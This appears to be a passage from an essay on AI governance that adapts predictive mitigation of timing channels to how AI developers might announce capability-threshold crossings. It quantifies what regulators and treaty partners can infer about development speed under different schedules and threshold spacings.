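*Predictive mitigation* comes close to doing this. Askarov, Zhang and Myers introduced it in 2010 to stop computers from revealing secrets through the timing of their responses. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* notes that the moment when a system sends a packet can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information. Predictive mitigation predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them only at those times, holding any that are ready early. If an output isn't ready in time, the system switches to a new schedule. In a common version, each miss doubles the time between scheduled releases.

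While the predictions hold, the timing reveals nothing new, so an observer learns only the dates of the misses. Because the gaps keep doubling, there can be at most about log₂ T misses in T periods, and each date takes at most log₂ T bits to describe. The total leakage is therefore at most about (log₂ T)² bits, whereas it could be T bits if each period could independently contain an output or not.

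Suppose a developer starts with three-month slots and announces at most one crossing in each. Over five years with up to five crossings, this rule allows 67 different records, or about 6 bits. Ordinary quarterly reports would allow nearly 16 bits.

The table shows three developers that start at month 0. All three miss the slot in month 3, so each developer's slots are then six months apart.

| Announcement date | Crossing date, one every six months | Crossing date, one every four months | Crossing date, every three months after the first |
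|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | Month 6 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
| Month 15 | Month 12 | Month 8 | Month 9 |
| Month 21 | Month 18 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Month 27 | Month 24 | Month 16 | Month 15 |
| Month 33 | Month 30 | Month 20 | Month 18 |

Observers see identical records for all three developers, though the second is 50 percent faster than the first and the third doubles its speed after its first crossing. A developer that needs a year for each crossing would also miss the month 9 slot and then announce once a year from month 21. Under this rule, observers can therefore tell roughly which speed band a developer is in, but not its speed within that band.

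Random progress makes the bands less reliable. In the five-threshold example, there is about a one in three chance that at least one crossing will come too late for its six-month slot. The slots would then be a year apart, and the developer would start to look half as fast as it is.

The third developer's last announcement comes 15 months late, and the public record contains no sign that the developer's progress accelerated. A regulator could accept this only if it received every crossing date immediately and in confidence. Emergency announcements between slots would undermine the rule, as they would any schedule.

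### Choosing the number and spacing of thresholds

A developer or regulator can also limit disclosure when it chooses the thresholds, before any are crossed. Suppose it keeps the first and last thresholds of the five-threshold example, which are eight doublings apart, and removes some in between. The average wait is the time from when a danger appears, at a random level between two thresholds, to the next announcement. The last column is for a developer that has promised to double its capability every six months but secretly doubles it every three.

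| Thresholds | Threshold spacing | First speed estimate | Error in the rate over 24 months | Average wait for a warning | Cheater's lead over the agreed level at its next crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2 doublings | After 6 months | 18% | 3 months | 2-fold |
| Three | 4 doublings | After 12 months | 18% | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Two | 8 doublings | After 24 months | 18% | 12 months | 16-fold |

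If the developer announces the week of each crossing, going from five thresholds to two reduces the count of possible histories from 33 bits to 15. Having fewer thresholds hides the speed for longer at the start and hides changes in speed along the way, but it doesn't hide the average speed over 24 months, because that estimate depends only on the total distance and the total time.

Wider spacing makes warnings later, as the table shows. A regulator could compensate by placing each threshold well below the corresponding danger, but many safeguards would take effect months before anyone needed them. Wider spacing would also give treaty partners fewer dates to check, and they would discover cheating later. Wide spacing is hard to avoid if the developer also adds noise. Cohen and colleagues' results imply that, for a private alarm to be reliable, the distance to the threshold must grow with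 the logarithm of the number of checks.

Uneven spacing doesn't hide the average speed if the developer publishes the distances; it only misleads careless readers. If the gaps were four, two, one and one doublings, the developer in the example would take about 12, 6, 3 and 3 months to cross them, and someone who assumed equal gaps would wrongly conclude that its speed had quadrupled.

Keeping the gaps between thresholds secret works better, especially if the gaps share a common scale. Suppose observers know only that each gap is between one and three doublings, with every value equally likely. If the developer draws each gap separately, the error in the estimated speed rises from 18 to 23 percent over 24 months and from 13 to 17 percent over 48. If it draws a single number and uses it for every gap, the error is 34 percent over 24 months and still 32 percent over 48. A delay that lengthens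 by a secret amount hides the speed equally well, but secret gaps do so without making any announcement late.

The drawback is that outsiders wouldn't know what a crossing meant. A software company can't judge how urgently to fix its products if it hears only that a model has passed threshold 3, whose level is undisclosed. The developer could explain what the model can do, but a more precise explanation would make the spacing easier to work out. Observers could also test the model after its release and place it on a public benchmark scale.

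An inspector could hold the exact threshold definitions and confirm each crossing. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the definitions in advance to prove that it hadn't moved the thresholds. Treaty partners would still have to trust the inspector's judgement that the thresholds were sensibly placed.
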